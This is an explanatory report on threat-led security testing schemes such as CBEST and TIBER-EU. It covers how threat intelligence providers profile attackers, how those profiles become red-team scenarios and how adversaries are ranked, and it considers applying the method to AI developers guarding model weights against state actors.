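# Building threat intelligence scenarios for security tests against top-tier state attackers

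## What is threat-led testing, and who takes part in it?

A threat-led test is a controlled attack on an organisation's live systems, modelled on the adversaries most likely to target it. Central banks and financial regulators have developed the method since 2014 to find out whether large banks, exchanges and payment systems could withstand a skilled and patient attacker. An outside company first studies who would want to attack the organisation, why, and how such attackers usually work. Professional testers then carry out an attack of that kind, with the consent of a few senior people but without the knowledge of the staff who defend the network. The best-known schemes are CBEST, which the Bank of England and its fellow regulators run for the British financial sector, and TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming), the European Central Bank's framework for the European Union.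 EU law calls the method "threat-led penetration testing".

### What an ordinary penetration test leaves out

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system. The tester usually examines one system or environment for software flaws and bad configuration, then hands over a list of findings. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), such tests give a detailed and useful view of technical weaknesses but do not cover the full course of a targeted attack on an entire organisation, including its people and procedures. A decade earlier, in ITPro's *Bank of England unveils cyber security framework*, a report on the launch of CBEST, Ian Glover, president of the security testers' body CREST, also argued that existing tests gave banks good assurance against "traditional attacks" but did not address more sophisticated attacks on critical assets.

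In a threat-led test, an outside company called the threat intelligence provider studies the organisation being tested and its adversaries. It identifies the threat actors (people, groups or state services that may attack) with a motive to target that organisation. The testers who carry out the simulated attack, called the red team, then imitate how those actors work, known as their tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs).

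The red team targets a critical function, a service whose disruption would do serious harm. For a British bank, that means harm to the stability of the financial system, the bank's own soundness, orderly markets or the bank's clients. The team works on live production systems, which makes the test risky. The ECB lists unexpected crashes, damage to critical systems and the loss or disclosure of data among the possible accidents. The organisation can halt the test at any moment.

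The defenders, or blue team, do not know that a test is under way. The preamble to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) explains that security staff who knew of a test would probably be more alert than on a normal working day, which would alter the outcome. The test shows the organisation whether an intruder can get in and, because it is secret, whether anyone notices and what they do next, but it does not produce a pass or fail result.

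### From a British scheme to European law

In June 2013 the Financial Policy Committee, the Bank of England body that monitors the stability of the financial system, recommended that the authorities work with the firms at its core to test and improve their resilience to cyber attack. CBEST, which opened on 10 June 2014, was part of the response, according to the Bank of England speech *Cyber resilience*. The Bank of England (2014) announced that the scheme would use intelligence from government and accredited companies to identify the likely attackers of a particular institution, then replicate their techniques. Andrew Gracie, the executive director who launched it, wanted to test the likely, high-impact attacks with the most potential to damage financial stability. Commercial intelligence companies had not previously had to meet accreditation standards backed by an enforceable code of conduct.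 CBEST is still running, and the Bank of England (2025) reports that a companion scheme, STAR-FS, has opened threat-led testing to a wider range of firms since 2024.

The ECB followed in 2018 with TIBER-EU, a common framework that national authorities adapt into their own versions, such as TIBER-NL in the Netherlands and TIBER-DE in Germany. Part of the purpose is to reduce duplicate testing by letting a bank that operates in several countries show the same test to all of its supervisors. The ECB revised the framework in January 2025 to fit the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU's 2022 law on the computer systems of financial firms.

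DORA made threat-led testing a legal duty for the most important firms. The Commission's Delegated Regulation, adopted on 13 February 2025 and published that June, sets out the details and closely follows TIBER-EU, including most of its team names. It covers systemically important banks, securities depositories and clearing houses, payment institutions that handle more than €150 billion a year, and the largest trading venues and insurers. Authorities may excuse a firm if they find that a test is not justified. Under TIBER-EU, firms usually run a test every three years.

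### The participants

The organisation under test runs the exercise and is responsible for its risks. Only its control team (called the control group in CBEST) manages the test and knows the details. The team's members are at the top of the chain through which staff escalate security incidents, so if a defender spots the red team and raises the alarm, the report reaches someone who can prevent a call to the police. The Bank of England advises that the team include one expert for each system in the test and as few other people as possible.

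Everyone else who defends the organisation belongs to the blue team, including staff at its suppliers.

Two hired parties, a threat intelligence provider and a red team, do most of the work in a threat-led test. The Bank of England's guide, *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* (2024 edition), requires the threat intelligence provider to give the organisation evidence-based profiles of the threat actors that might reasonably target it, an account of what those actors could find out about its critical functions, and a set of threat scenarios. A threat scenario describes who would attack, why, and by what path. The red team, whose company CBEST calls the penetration testing provider, turns each threat scenario into an attack scenario, the executable version in its test plan, and carries it out. European rules require the intelligence provider to come from outside the organisation and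 its staff to be separate from the red team, even where one company supplies both.

The Commission requires at least two people for the intelligence work and three for the red team, each group led by a manager with at least five years' experience.

A public authority follows the test throughout. In CBEST the regulator proposes the critical functions and agrees the threat scenarios before the attack begins. In TIBER-EU the authority appoints a test manager, who validates the scope and can withhold official recognition if, for example, someone has warned the defenders about the test.

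### The order of events

CBEST divides a test into four phases, and the European schemes divide it into three. The difference is mostly in the labels, because TIBER-EU counts the intelligence work and the attack as two parts of a single testing phase.

In the first phase, the organisation sets up its control team, hires the two providers and agrees the scope with the authority. The scope document lists the critical functions, the systems that support them and the flags. A flag is a concrete objective for the red team, such as access to a named system. Under TIBER-EU, every system in scope needs at least one flag. This phase takes about six weeks in CBEST, while the ECB allows up to six months.

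The intelligence phase comes next. The Bank of England allows roughly ten weeks for it, including a workshop where the provider discusses its findings with the regulator and the red team presents a draft test plan. The Commission estimates about four weeks for gathering the intelligence alone.

The attack is the longest phase, at about 14 weeks in CBEST and at least 12 under the EU rules. The red team does reconnaissance, tries to compromise a first system, then moves through the network towards the flags. If it gets stuck, the control team may give it a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that the test can still cover the later stages.

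The blue team learns what has happened only at closure. Attackers and defenders write their own accounts, replay the attack together and discuss what each side saw. The organisation then draws up a plan to fix the weaknesses, and its supervisors check that it does so.

The nominal schedule for a CBEST test adds up to about 34 weeks, but a test now takes nine to twelve months on average. The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* (2016) gave an average of six to seven months.

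### The golden thread

In its 2016 guide, the Bank of England used the phrase "golden thread" for the unifying principle that anyone should be able to trace every activity in the test back to the organisation's role in the wider economy and to the credible threats to that role.

Suppose the regulator selects a bank's payments service. The control team names the systems the service depends on, and agrees with the regulator which compromises would matter, such as an unauthorised change to payment records. The intelligence provider looks for threat actors with the motive and means to cause those compromises, and writes its scenarios around them. The red team builds its plan from the scenarios. It should be possible to trace each step of that plan back through the scenario and the threat actor to the payments service, and from there to the people who would suffer if payments went wrong. The Bank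 of England also wants the scope to determine the schedule, so if the agreed scope needs more than 14 weeks of testing, the control team has to plan for more.

Threat-led testing bases each step of a test on evidence about the attacker it imitates. A provider profiling a criminal gang with a long record of bank theft has plenty of evidence to use. It has far less when the most likely attacker is a state service that seldom leaves public traces. This problem is most severe for AI developers.

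### Model weights and top-tier state actors

The ECB wrote TIBER-EU so that organisations outside finance could use it, and a company that trains AI models has a reason to. Its most valuable asset is the file of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights would need only the model's architecture, which the weights themselves may reveal, and modest computing power to run the model, free of the developer's monitoring and restrictions. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adds that stolen weights are useful immediately, whereas a stolen research idea helps only someone able to train a model with it. As models become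 more important for national security, the thieves of most concern are states, which RAND found commercial companies often left out of their discussions. The method needs one adjustment for AI companies, because in finance a function is critical if disrupting it does harm, and copying weights disrupts nothing. Flags can accommodate this, since they cover breaches of confidentiality as well as damage and outages.

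States differ enormously in capability, and each state puts more effort into some targets than others. A top-tier state actor is one of the few most capable state services, working with large resources against a high-priority target. The usual scale for comparing attackers comes from RAND's 2024 report, which defines five operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5.

| Level | Typical operation | People | Time | Budget, up to |
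|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional, opportunistic | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates; also insiders, who have fewer resources but access | 10 | Several months | $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state services | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

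The thousand people at OC5 include specialists in human intelligence and physical operations as well as hackers, and their expertise is "years ahead of the (public) state of the art". They also have legal cover, the power to intercept communications, and infrastructure and access that their state has developed over decades. RAND's researchers point out that a state can reuse such capabilities across operations, so a single attack costs it much less than an outsider would pay to build them.

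The levels grade operations, not organisations. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but OC5 covers only the handful that the most capable states give the highest priority. One service might therefore run an OC4 operation against one AI developer and an OC5 operation against another. The boundaries between levels are also imprecise, since RAND describes them as thresholds along a continuum.

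A threat-led test is tiny compared with these figures. Three testers working for 12 weeks would satisfy the European minimum. The Bank of England concedes that its testing providers are more constrained than even ordinary attackers, who may have months to prepare and who ignore the legal and ethical limits that bind the providers. A test can use the methods of an OC5 operation, as far as they are known, but it cannot come near the scale.

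The scheme dates from 2024. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, also at RAND, reprinted its five attacker levels unchanged and applied them to the theft of algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind the models. The 2024 report paired each attacker level with a security level, the protection needed to withstand it. The 2026 report sets separate security levels for weights and for insights, so a developer might aim for level 4 on weights and level 2 on insights. Practitioners use the security levels as shorthand. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, assumed that most of the audience had read the 2024 report and explained level 5 simply as being the priority target of a nation state's cyber effort.

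## How does an adversary profile become an attack scenario?

Besides a profile of the threat actor, a red team needs to know which system to target, where to get in, what to do next and what would count as success before it can start work. CBEST and TIBER-EU both turn the profile into a plan through a sequence of documents, each written by one party and reviewed by others.

### CBEST's intelligence phase, from scope to test plan

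The phase lasts about ten weeks and begins with what the Bank of England calls direction. The control team sends the agreed scope document to both hired companies, so the testers can start planning while the threat intelligence provider is still collecting intelligence.

The control team also briefs the provider on the organisation itself, including its sites and suppliers, a business and technical overview of each system in scope, its own threat assessment, its internet domains and address ranges, and recent attacks. The briefing can include project names, naming conventions and the names of secret assets. The provider can search leaked material for these terms, and a match may point to an unnoticed breach.

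In a "grey box" test, the organisation gives the provider some inside knowledge, whereas attackers in a "black box" test start with none. The Bank of England says that the internal network is often the hardest thing to learn about by legal and ethical means, and that critical functions and the systems beneath them leave few traces on the public internet. A real attacker could spend months finding out, while the provider has a few weeks. The ECB takes the same approach in TIBER-EU but limits what the organisation should hand over to information an advanced attacker could have obtained with more time and no legal or ethical restraint. How much this limit excludes depends on which attacker the parties have in mind. A top-tier state actor can recruit staff and intercept communications, so very few internal documents would be out of its reach.

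At the end of the direction stage, the provider writes a Threat Intelligence Plan, which is essentially a schedule. The organisation uses it to discuss dates with the regulator and sends it to the red team.

During targeting, the next stage, the provider studies the organisation as an attacker would when preparing an operation. It starts with the whole organisation and then narrows its focus, because an intruder usually needs a foothold outside a critical function before moving towards it. The resulting Targeting Report describes the people, processes and infrastructure that an attacker could exploit across the systems in scope. It covers both information that the organisation publishes on purpose and information that has leaked. The provider avoids direct contact with the organisation's systems as far as possible, since the security staff might notice.

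If the provider finds a major vulnerability or an imminent threat, it must tell the control team immediately, and the organisation is free to fix the problem. The red team can still simulate the flaw later, so early disclosure does not disadvantage the testers.

The third stage produces the Threat Intelligence Report, which summarises the main threats, profiles the highest-scoring threat actors in detail and sets out scenarios in which one of them attacks the organisation. The provider builds its targeting work into these scenarios. If it found an exposed server, the threat actor in the scenario exploits that server. The Bank of England describes the scenarios as fictional but wants them to follow real attacks in their motives, objectives and methods. Each scenario has to give the objective and target, the actor and its intent, the TTPs, and the stages of the attack in a standard vocabulary.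 This is usually MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers have used.

Each scenario's objective has to correspond to at least one system in scope, but the evidence is not always that specific. The Bank of England accepts that a provider may find nothing about threats to a particular function and may have to use evidence of a more general threat to the organisation. The golden thread, the chain that should connect each test step to a credible threat, then depends on an inference that the general threat applies to that function, before the red team has planned anything.

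The red team leads the fourth stage, scenario development, and turns the scenarios into a draft Penetration Test Plan. The testers and the provider together work out the most relevant path an attacker could take to each agreed compromise, and record which defences its steps would test. When several scenarios begin the same way, the team may carry out the shared steps once and branch afterwards. The draft must still show which scenario and system each step comes from.

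The control team receives first drafts of the provider's two reports, passes them to the red team, and meets the provider and the red team at an intelligence workshop. The regulator then gets at least a week to read the second drafts before the validation workshop, a three-hour meeting of all the parties. There, the provider presents its reports, the regulator comments, and the red team presents its draft plan with the proposed dates, risk controls and escalation procedures. The provider must incorporate the regulator's comments before its reports are final. Delivering the final reports formally transfers responsibility from the provider to the red team.

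| CBEST document | Writer | Who reviews or accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat Intelligence Plan | Threat intelligence provider | The control team comments; the regulator receives it for information |
| Targeting Report | Threat intelligence provider | The control team accepts it, once the regulator's comments are in |
| Threat Intelligence Report | Threat intelligence provider | The control team accepts it, once the regulator's comments are in |
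| Draft Penetration Test Plan | Red team | The control team, regulator and provider comment; the control team approves the final plan |

An executive sponsor at the organisation is accountable for all four documents.

### Insiders and suppliers

The Bank of England requires providers to consider two routes of attack in every CBEST test, a malicious insider and a compromised supplier, whatever the profiles contain. Either may act independently or as part of someone else's attack, so a scenario can include an employee sponsored by a state.

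Insider scenarios take longer to set up because the red team and the control team have to agree on the simulated insider's account type, privileges and knowledge of the business. The Bank of England suggests enlisting real staff or suppliers and using their actual user profiles and devices, which makes the simulation more realistic and harder for security staff to spot. These scenarios test controls inside the network, where defences may be weaker than at the perimeter.

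Both routes are now standard. The Bank of England reviewed 13 CBEST tests from 2025 and found that the most common scenarios centred on supplier compromise, social engineering and malicious insiders. The actors that providers chose most often included highly capable state services, organised criminal groups and insiders. The Bank gave no figures for each type of actor, so the review does not show how many tests simulated a state.

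Insider scenarios have an advantage when little is known about the adversary, because the tester begins with legitimate access and the scenario depends less on knowing the adversary's tools for breaking in. The provider still has to argue that the adversary would recruit or coerce someone, and that it would choose this organisation.

### TIBER-EU's five steps

The ECB's indicative time for the same work is four to six weeks. As well as the scope document, the provider may have a Generic Threat Landscape report on the geopolitical and criminal threats to a country's financial sector. National authorities decide whether to produce one, and if none exists, the provider develops the general picture itself. Norway uses a report on the whole Nordic region from Nordic Financial CERT, a cyber security body for the financial sector, according to Norges Bank's *TIBER-NO Targeted Threat Intelligence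 Report Guidance* (2026). A shared report saves work and gives every test the same starting point, but any threat it omits could be missing from all of a country's tests.

The organisation supplies a briefing here too, and much of it concerns attackers' motives. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Targeted Threat Intelligence Report Guidance* (2025) lists topics such as clients who might interest foreign intelligence agencies, specialised research or intellectual property, possible mergers, and the countries where important suppliers are based. An AI developer could cover most of these topics as easily as a bank could. The provider then develops a set of scenarios in five steps.

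The provider first contextualises the critical functions by adding intelligence to the plain descriptions in the scope document. The ECB's example is deposit taking and savings. The scope document might break this function down into current accounts, savings accounts, cards and so on. It might justify including the function on the grounds that a disruption would stop customers from reaching their deposits or making payments, and that a shortage of liquidity might spread through the economy. The provider uses what it has learned about the organisation and the threat landscape to work out who would want to attack that function.

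The provider also contextualises the flags, which are the red team's objectives, by adding how an attacker would pursue each one in this organisation, for instance by using details from staff profiles on social media or a weakness in an underlying system. The provider and the organisation check the flags again when the report is nearly finished, and the flags can still change during the attack itself.

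Identifying the threat actors is the third step. The provider starts with broad categories, moves on to specific actors and ranks them by intent and capability. It must explain, with evidence, why each actor would attack these functions, and why it left others out. The ECB gives the example of "APTXX", an invented advanced persistent threat (APT), meaning a skilled group that runs long campaigns, often for a state. The group works for country X and has long targeted Europe. Until recently its disruptive attacks avoided finance, but this June it put a neighbouring country's central payment processor out of action for two weeks. Country X has now ordered the group to look for a way into European payment institutions, so that it can shut them down if tensions rise further.

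The provider can then set out the match between actors and functions in a table. The ECB's guidance contains this example:

| Threat actor | Asset management | Payment processes | Processing of personal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor 1 (organised crime) | Financial gain: theft of money | Financial gain: fraudulent transfers | Financial gain: theft and sale of personal data |
| Actor 2 (organised crime) | Financial gain: theft of money; theft and sale or use of market-sensitive information | Financial gain: theft of money | Financial gain: theft and sale of personal data |
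| Actor 3, APTxx (nation state) | Espionage: theft of confidential information | (blank) | Espionage: monitoring opponents |

In the written example, the state group is preparing to shut down payments, but the payments cell in the group's row of the table is blank. The two are probably separate illustrations that share a placeholder name. But a provider could easily make the same omission in a real table by filling in the row from a group's record of espionage and overlooking a change in its orders.

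The written example also assumes an unusually well-informed provider. A provider can document a two-week outage from public reports, but it will hardly ever have evidence that a government gave its own service a particular order. In practice, it would have to infer the order from later attacks or the political situation. The ECB wants the assessment to concern specific actors, although it also accepts a profile of a generic class of actor in the final report.

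In the fourth step the provider determines the actor's tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) and maps them to MITRE ATT&CK. A tactic is what the attacker is trying to do, a technique is a general way of doing it, and a procedure is a specific instance of the technique. In the ECB's example the flag is the theft of sensitive data. The tactic is exfiltration, the technique is automated exfiltration, and the procedures are the ways two known pieces of malware have done it. A provider can fill in the tactics and techniques for almost any actor by reasoning from the objective, but it can fill in the procedures only if someone has detected that actor, or a similar one, and published the details.

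Writing the scenarios is the last step. The provider produces a longlist of short, high-level scenarios, and the organisation chooses from it. The provider then expands the selected scenarios into a narrative and a detailed attack path with references to ATT&CK. These go into the Targeted Threat Intelligence Report, TIBER-EU's equivalent of both CBEST reports. The control team sends the finished report to the test manager, and the red team bases its planning on the approved version.

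### The rules for choosing scenarios

A longlist should normally contain at least six scenarios. Norges Bank expects six to ten, and has the provider cut its list of threat actors to three before writing any scenarios. Together, the scenarios must target every critical function in scope. The ECB wants them varied enough for a substantive debate between the control team and the test manager, who discuss the list with the provider and the red team at a selection meeting.

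The head of the control team then selects at least three. The final set must contain:

- a scenario that compromises the availability of a service, for example by an outage
- a scenario that compromises the integrity of data, for example by altering records
- a scenario that compromises the confidentiality of information, for example by theft

A scenario may involve more than one kind of damage. The selected scenarios should cover a good range of functions, but need not cover all of them. If an outside technology supplier takes part in the test, at least one scenario has to cover the supplier's systems.

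Within these limits, the head of the control team weighs the provider's recommendation, the test manager's advice, the organisation's size and risk profile, and the red team's judgement of what is feasible. The ECB adds two factors, the scenarios used in earlier tests and the likely need for leg-ups, which are help the control team gives to testers who get stuck. How much noise a scenario will make also matters, because it can affect the order in which the red team runs the scenarios.

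The feasibility criterion sensibly excludes scenarios that nobody can carry out, but the more a scenario depends on capabilities that only a state has, the more likely it is to be excluded too. The three kinds of damage could cause a different difficulty for an AI developer that adopted the scheme voluntarily. If its overriding concern were theft of model weights, the minimum set of three scenarios would guarantee only one about theft. The developer could add more theft scenarios or write theft into all three.

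The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), written for the large banks that the ECB supervises directly, notes that only DORA and its technical standards are legally binding, and that TIBER-EU explains how to carry them out. Under the ECB's guidance on the intelligence report, the report "shall" include the three scenarios and the three kinds of damage, whereas the parties should generally expect a longlist of six.

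### Scenario X

At most one of the chosen scenarios, which TIBER-EU calls scenario X, may depart from the threat intelligence. The provider can use it to anticipate methods not yet observed, combine cyber attack with other means, or explore a route that matters greatly to the organisation but that no known actor has taken. The ECB still requires the provider to tailor the scenario to the organisation and base it on expected changes in the threat landscape.

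Scenario X also has more flexible timing than the other scenarios. The parties can leave details open until the attack phase. If they have not chosen a scenario X by then, they can convert an ordinary scenario into one during the attack, provided the test manager, the control team and the red team agree.

National authorities interpret scenario X differently. Norges Bank allows one that does rest on intelligence, for example one that combines several threat actors. It also suggests trying out technologies that attackers have not yet been seen to use, such as AI, quantum computing and deepfakes. At least the AI example is already out of date, since the Bank of England lists AI-driven automation among the techniques that highly capable attackers use. A provider could therefore put it in an ordinary scenario and keep scenario X for something else.

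A TIBER-EU test has three or more scenarios, and scenario X is the obvious one for an adversary that seldom leaves evidence. Because it is only one of them, a provider with nothing firm to report about top-tier state actors could not build a whole test on speculation about them.

### What goes into a scenario

The Bank of England's *STAR-FS Threat Intelligence Report Specification* (2024), written for the companion scheme to CBEST, is the most detailed public specification of a threat scenario. It sets a minimum that providers should extend. Each scenario is based on a threat profile, which gives the actor's type and country, motivation, intended effect, usual target sectors and places, resources, skills and tolerance for risk. The profile then describes the actor's methods in six stages: reconnaissance, preparation, infiltration, entrenchment, compromise and exploitation. These stages are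 a variant of the "kill chain", a model of intrusions that researchers at the American defence company Lockheed Martin published in 2011. If the provider cannot identify a particular group, it may profile a class of actor and leave the name blank.

The Bank of England emphasizes motive because the testers already know the technical side of an attack but tend to lack an understanding of the people behind it. That understanding helps them choose and justify their methods. Senior managers also want to know who attacked them and why.

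The scenario retells this material as a story. The Bank of England borrows a five-part model of drama that the German writer Gustav Freytag published in 1863, and maps the stages of an attack onto it:

| Part of the story | Part of the scenario | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Exposition | Exposition | The setting, the threat actor and the target |
| Rising action | Mobilisation | Reconnaissance and preparation |
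| Climax | Breach | Infiltration and entrenchment |
| Falling action | Harm | Compromise of the critical function and exploitation of the result |
| Dénouement | Aftermath | The effect on the target and the actor's further actions |

The argument for writing the scenario as a story is that people find stories engaging and remember them. A story also separates what testers must treat as fixed from what they can improvise. But it has to be complete, which is a drawback the specification does not discuss. A provider with no evidence about how an actor entrenches itself must still write something under "breach", and readers cannot tell the invented part from the documented part without going back to the profile.

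### How motive narrows method

The Bank of England illustrates the use of a scenario with an example from a 2016 CBEST paper on threat modelling. In the example, the intelligence services of a major state want to get into the systems that run a British bank's high-frequency trading algorithms, so that they can cause the greatest possible disruption in a future crisis. They would rather not cause that disruption, since they expect the threat alone to put pressure on the British government.

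Most of the operation follows from that aim. The service does not know when the crisis will come, so its access has to last. Any one way in may close when the bank replaces a machine or an employee leaves, so the service wants several, each very hard to detect. If the bank discovered the intrusion early, it would close the access and the government would have nothing to fear.

When choosing an entry point, the operators in the example may prefer not to use existing infiltrations, and they may target the legal staff attached to the trading operation before considering the bank's general help desk or the administrators of its customer database. The paper does not give reasons, but plausible ones are that somebody else's intrusion might already have attracted attention, and that a lawyer who works with the trading team is close to the target without being an obvious person to monitor.

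As a STAR-FS story, this scenario would begin with an exposition covering the political tension and the importance of the trading platform. During mobilisation, the service would study who works with the trading team. The breach would start with a lawyer's account and end with several hidden points of access. Most of the harm would be potential, and the aftermath would take place as much in government offices as in the bank.

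The profile shortens the red team's list of testing activities, since some become essential, some are optional and others can be dropped. A criminal gang targeting the same bank would produce a different list, because it would want to get money out before anyone reacted and would have little reason to maintain spare points of access for years.

Everything in this example depends on the first sentence being right. If the service wanted to copy the algorithms instead, it would need to remove data only once and could then leave. It would target different people, tolerate a different level of noise and work to a different timetable. The red team would probably still find weaknesses by following the wrong story, so the test results would not reveal the mistake.

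### From threat scenario to attack scenario

An attack scenario sets out what the testers will do, on which systems and by what date. In CBEST the red team starts drafting it during the intelligence phase and has a working draft ready for the validation workshop. In TIBER-EU the red team writes its test plan after the test manager approves the intelligence report, and the ECB allows two to three weeks for this.

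Attack scenarios have similar contents in TIBER-EU and CBEST. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025), each scenario names the simulated actor with its motives and goals, the critical function and the systems behind it, the kind of damage, and the flags. It describes the expected attack path in ATT&CK terms and divides the schedule into phases for getting in, moving through the network to act on the objective, and getting out. It also lists the risk controls and the leg-ups the team may need, with who has to provide each one and by when. In CBEST, the team adds success criteria for every step.

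In the trading example, a flag might be lasting access to a system that runs the algorithms. In the "in" part, the testers would try to gain initial access through the legal staff. If that had not worked by an agreed date, the control team could give them an ordinary account like a lawyer's, and the test would continue from there. In the "through" part, the testers would move towards the trading systems and create several points of access, which the blue team might or might not notice.

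Acting on the objective, which completes the "through" part, is normally the difficult step, because testers could bring down a live trading platform. The Bank of England allows the team to stop once it reaches a position from which it could launch a destructive attack, although it warns that this has less impact than a full test. Stopping there would lose little in the trading example, because the simulated service wants the position but hopes never to use it, so the testers would stop at about the same point as the adversary. If the scenario had the state destroying the platform, the test would leave out the attack's last step.

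The ECB describes scenario writing as creative work and expects several options for each phase, in case the first fails. The red team may change its methods during the attack and use TTPs that are not in the plan. It may also combine threat actors with similar aims in one scenario to draw on a wider set of techniques.

This freedom makes the exercise a better test of the defences but a less exact imitation of the adversary. Once the red team has merged two actors' techniques, added fallback options and accepted a leg-up, the attack may not closely resemble any single group. It should still keep the adversary's goal and general style of operation, such as patience and a preference for stealth. That could be enough when little is known about a state actor's specific tools, provided that the goal and style are based on good evidence.

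The provider stays involved after the handover. In both schemes it can pass new intelligence to the testers during the attack, and in CBEST it also updates its reports.

### What is probable and what comes next

CBEST and TIBER-EU differ in how far a scenario may go beyond what the threat actor is known to have done. The Bank of England wants the Threat Intelligence Report to concentrate on what is "probable rather than theoretically possible". The ECB tells providers to consider the actor's next moves and any new avenues it might explore, not just historical data, and allows them "creative freedom" in forecasting its attacks. This applies to ordinary scenarios as well as to scenario X.

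CBEST and TIBER-EU differ less in practice than these phrases suggest. The ECB also prefers realistic scenarios to theoretically possible ones, and wants them to draw on real attacks. In the STAR-FS specification, the Bank of England calls predicting a future situation from the current one a key aspect of the report. The frameworks differ mainly in emphasis, since a CBEST provider has to show that a step is likely, while a TIBER-EU provider may also justify it as a plausible next move.

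That matters much more for a top-tier state actor than for a criminal gang with dozens of documented attacks, whose next move will probably resemble its last. If "probable" means that someone has seen the actor do it, a CBEST scenario will reflect the operations that were caught, which are likely the less skilful ones. A TIBER-EU provider can go beyond observed operations, but each forecast weakens the connection to evidence that gives a threat-led test its authority.

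Norges Bank tells providers to add plausible future TTPs to every scenario, so that the scenarios do not focus too much on past attacks, and to distinguish these hypothetical TTPs clearly from those supported by evidence. If the red team keeps this distinction in its test plan and final report, the organisation can tell whether its defences failed against something a real adversary has done or something the provider imagined.

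## How are adversaries ranked, and what happens to those rarely seen?

A threat intelligence provider usually finds more threat actors than a test can imitate, so it has to rank them. Under Norges Bank's limit of three actors, a state service ranked fourth would be left out of the test, however capable it was.

STAR-FS has the most explicit public method for ranking adversaries. Providers present their profiles in order of severity and write scenarios mainly for the highest-scoring actors.

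### The two scores behind severity

The Bank of England's STAR-FS specification describes severity as a threat's capability to compromise the resilience of a critical service. Providers work it out from a capability score and an activity score.

The capability score summarises five fields:

- resources, meaning the people, technology and money available to the actor
- skills, both strategic and tactical
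- resolve, or how much harm the actor can suffer and still continue its hostile activity
- access to the target, for example through suppliers, bribed or coerced insiders, a poorly protected network or earlier successful intrusions
- risk sensitivity, or how much danger the actor will accept to reach its goals

The provider condenses these fields into a rating of High, Medium or Low. The Bank does not say how much each field should count, or whether it should raise or lower the rating. A state service that would abandon an operation rather than risk exposure might score lower for its low risk tolerance, yet the same caution makes it harder to catch.

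A provider can fill in much of this without evidence of a recent attack. It can estimate a state's resources from the size of that state's services, and it can study the organisation to find which suppliers or employees might offer a way in.

The activity score does need incidents, because it depends on the date of the last one. The Bank gives these bands as an example:

| Last known incident | Activity score |
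|---|---|
| Less than 30 days ago | Very active |
| 30 to 60 days ago | Newly active |
| More than 60 days ago | Inactive |
| No incidents | No activity |

Providers may choose other bands, but they must look back at least two months. They also list each known incident with its effect and seriousness. In the Bank's example, only the date affects the activity score, so a minor incident last week raises it more than a severe one last year. Motive affects neither score, although the profile describes it in detail.

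Each profile also has a grade for the quality of the intelligence behind it. The Bank suggests the "5x5x5" system from the UK National Intelligence Model, which suits cases where the recipient does not know the original source. It has three five-point scales:

| Source | Information | Handling |
|---|---|---|
| A: always reliable | 1: certainly true | 1: open, no restrictions |
| B: mostly reliable | 2: the source knows it first-hand, the collector does not | 2: clients only |
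| C: sometimes reliable | 3: second-hand but corroborated | 3: specific clients |
| D: unreliable | 4: impossible to judge | 4: specific clients, with conditions |
| E: untested | 5: probably false or malicious | 5: no sharing without authority |

If a security company that the provider trusts reports a state intrusion but withholds the evidence, the provider might grade the report B41, meaning that the source is mostly reliable, the information is impossible to judge and anyone may read it. The Bank leaves this grade out of the severity score. An actor can therefore be rated "very active" because of a doubtful report of an attack last week, while another is rated "inactive" despite solid proof that it attacked last year.

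CBEST also scores actors, but it may not do so in the same way as STAR-FS. The Bank of England's 2024 guide asks for detailed profiles of the "highest-scored threats", a phrase the Bank had already used in 2016, but leaves the scoring method to a separate CBEST report specification. The 2016 CBEST paper on threat modelling analyses capability under almost the same headings as STAR-FS, so the capability half of the calculation is probably similar. It is unclear whether CBEST also scores recent activity.

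### An illustrative ranking

The Bank assigns no numbers to the STAR-FS bands and gives no formula for combining them. To see how the scores could interact, suppose a provider scores Low, Medium and High capability as 1, 2 and 3, and scores inactive, newly active and very active the same way. The provider is comparing a criminal group that attacked someone last week with a state service that has had no public incident for 400 days.

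| Actor | Capability | Activity | Scores added | Scores multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | Medium (2) | Very active (3) | 5 | 6 |
| State service | High (3) | Inactive (1) | 4 | 3 |

The criminal group ranks first whether the provider adds or multiplies the scores. Even a low-capability gang that attacked last week would tie with the state service, at 4 if the scores are added and 3 if they are multiplied.

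The state service could score even lower. If the provider looks back only the minimum two months, it will miss the incident 400 days ago and might record "no activity". If that counts as zero, the service's severity will also be zero, whatever its capability, because the scores are multiplied.

Part of the problem is that the capability scale stops at High. On RAND's scale of attackers, a top-priority state operation can cost a thousand times as much as a crime syndicate's. In this ranking, that difference adds one point to an adversary's score, while an incident last week adds two points more than an old one.

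A provider could avoid this result by sorting actors by capability and using activity only to break ties, or by giving capability more weight. In a weighted sum, capability would have to count more than twice as much as activity for the state service to come first. The STAR-FS specification permits both methods.

### Why silence means different things

An incident affects the activity score only if someone notices the intrusion, connects it to an actor and shares the finding in a form that reaches the provider. The score therefore measures how often others detect and report an actor, which may differ greatly from how often the actor attacks. Skilled state services work hard to avoid detection, and their scores fall as they get better at it.

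The provider's sources add to the effect. According to the Bank of England's *Understanding Cyber Threat Intelligence Operations* (2016), CBEST concentrates on public information, technical evidence such as logs and malicious code, and covert online sources, such as closed forums that analysts join under false identities. Commercial companies can reach these sources most easily, and using them avoids the legal risks of running agents or intercepting communications. This kind of collection can detect criminals who trade tools and stolen data in forums, but a state service that builds its own tools has less reason to appear there. *The CTI Echo Chamber* (2026) also found that published reporting on threat actors is uneven.

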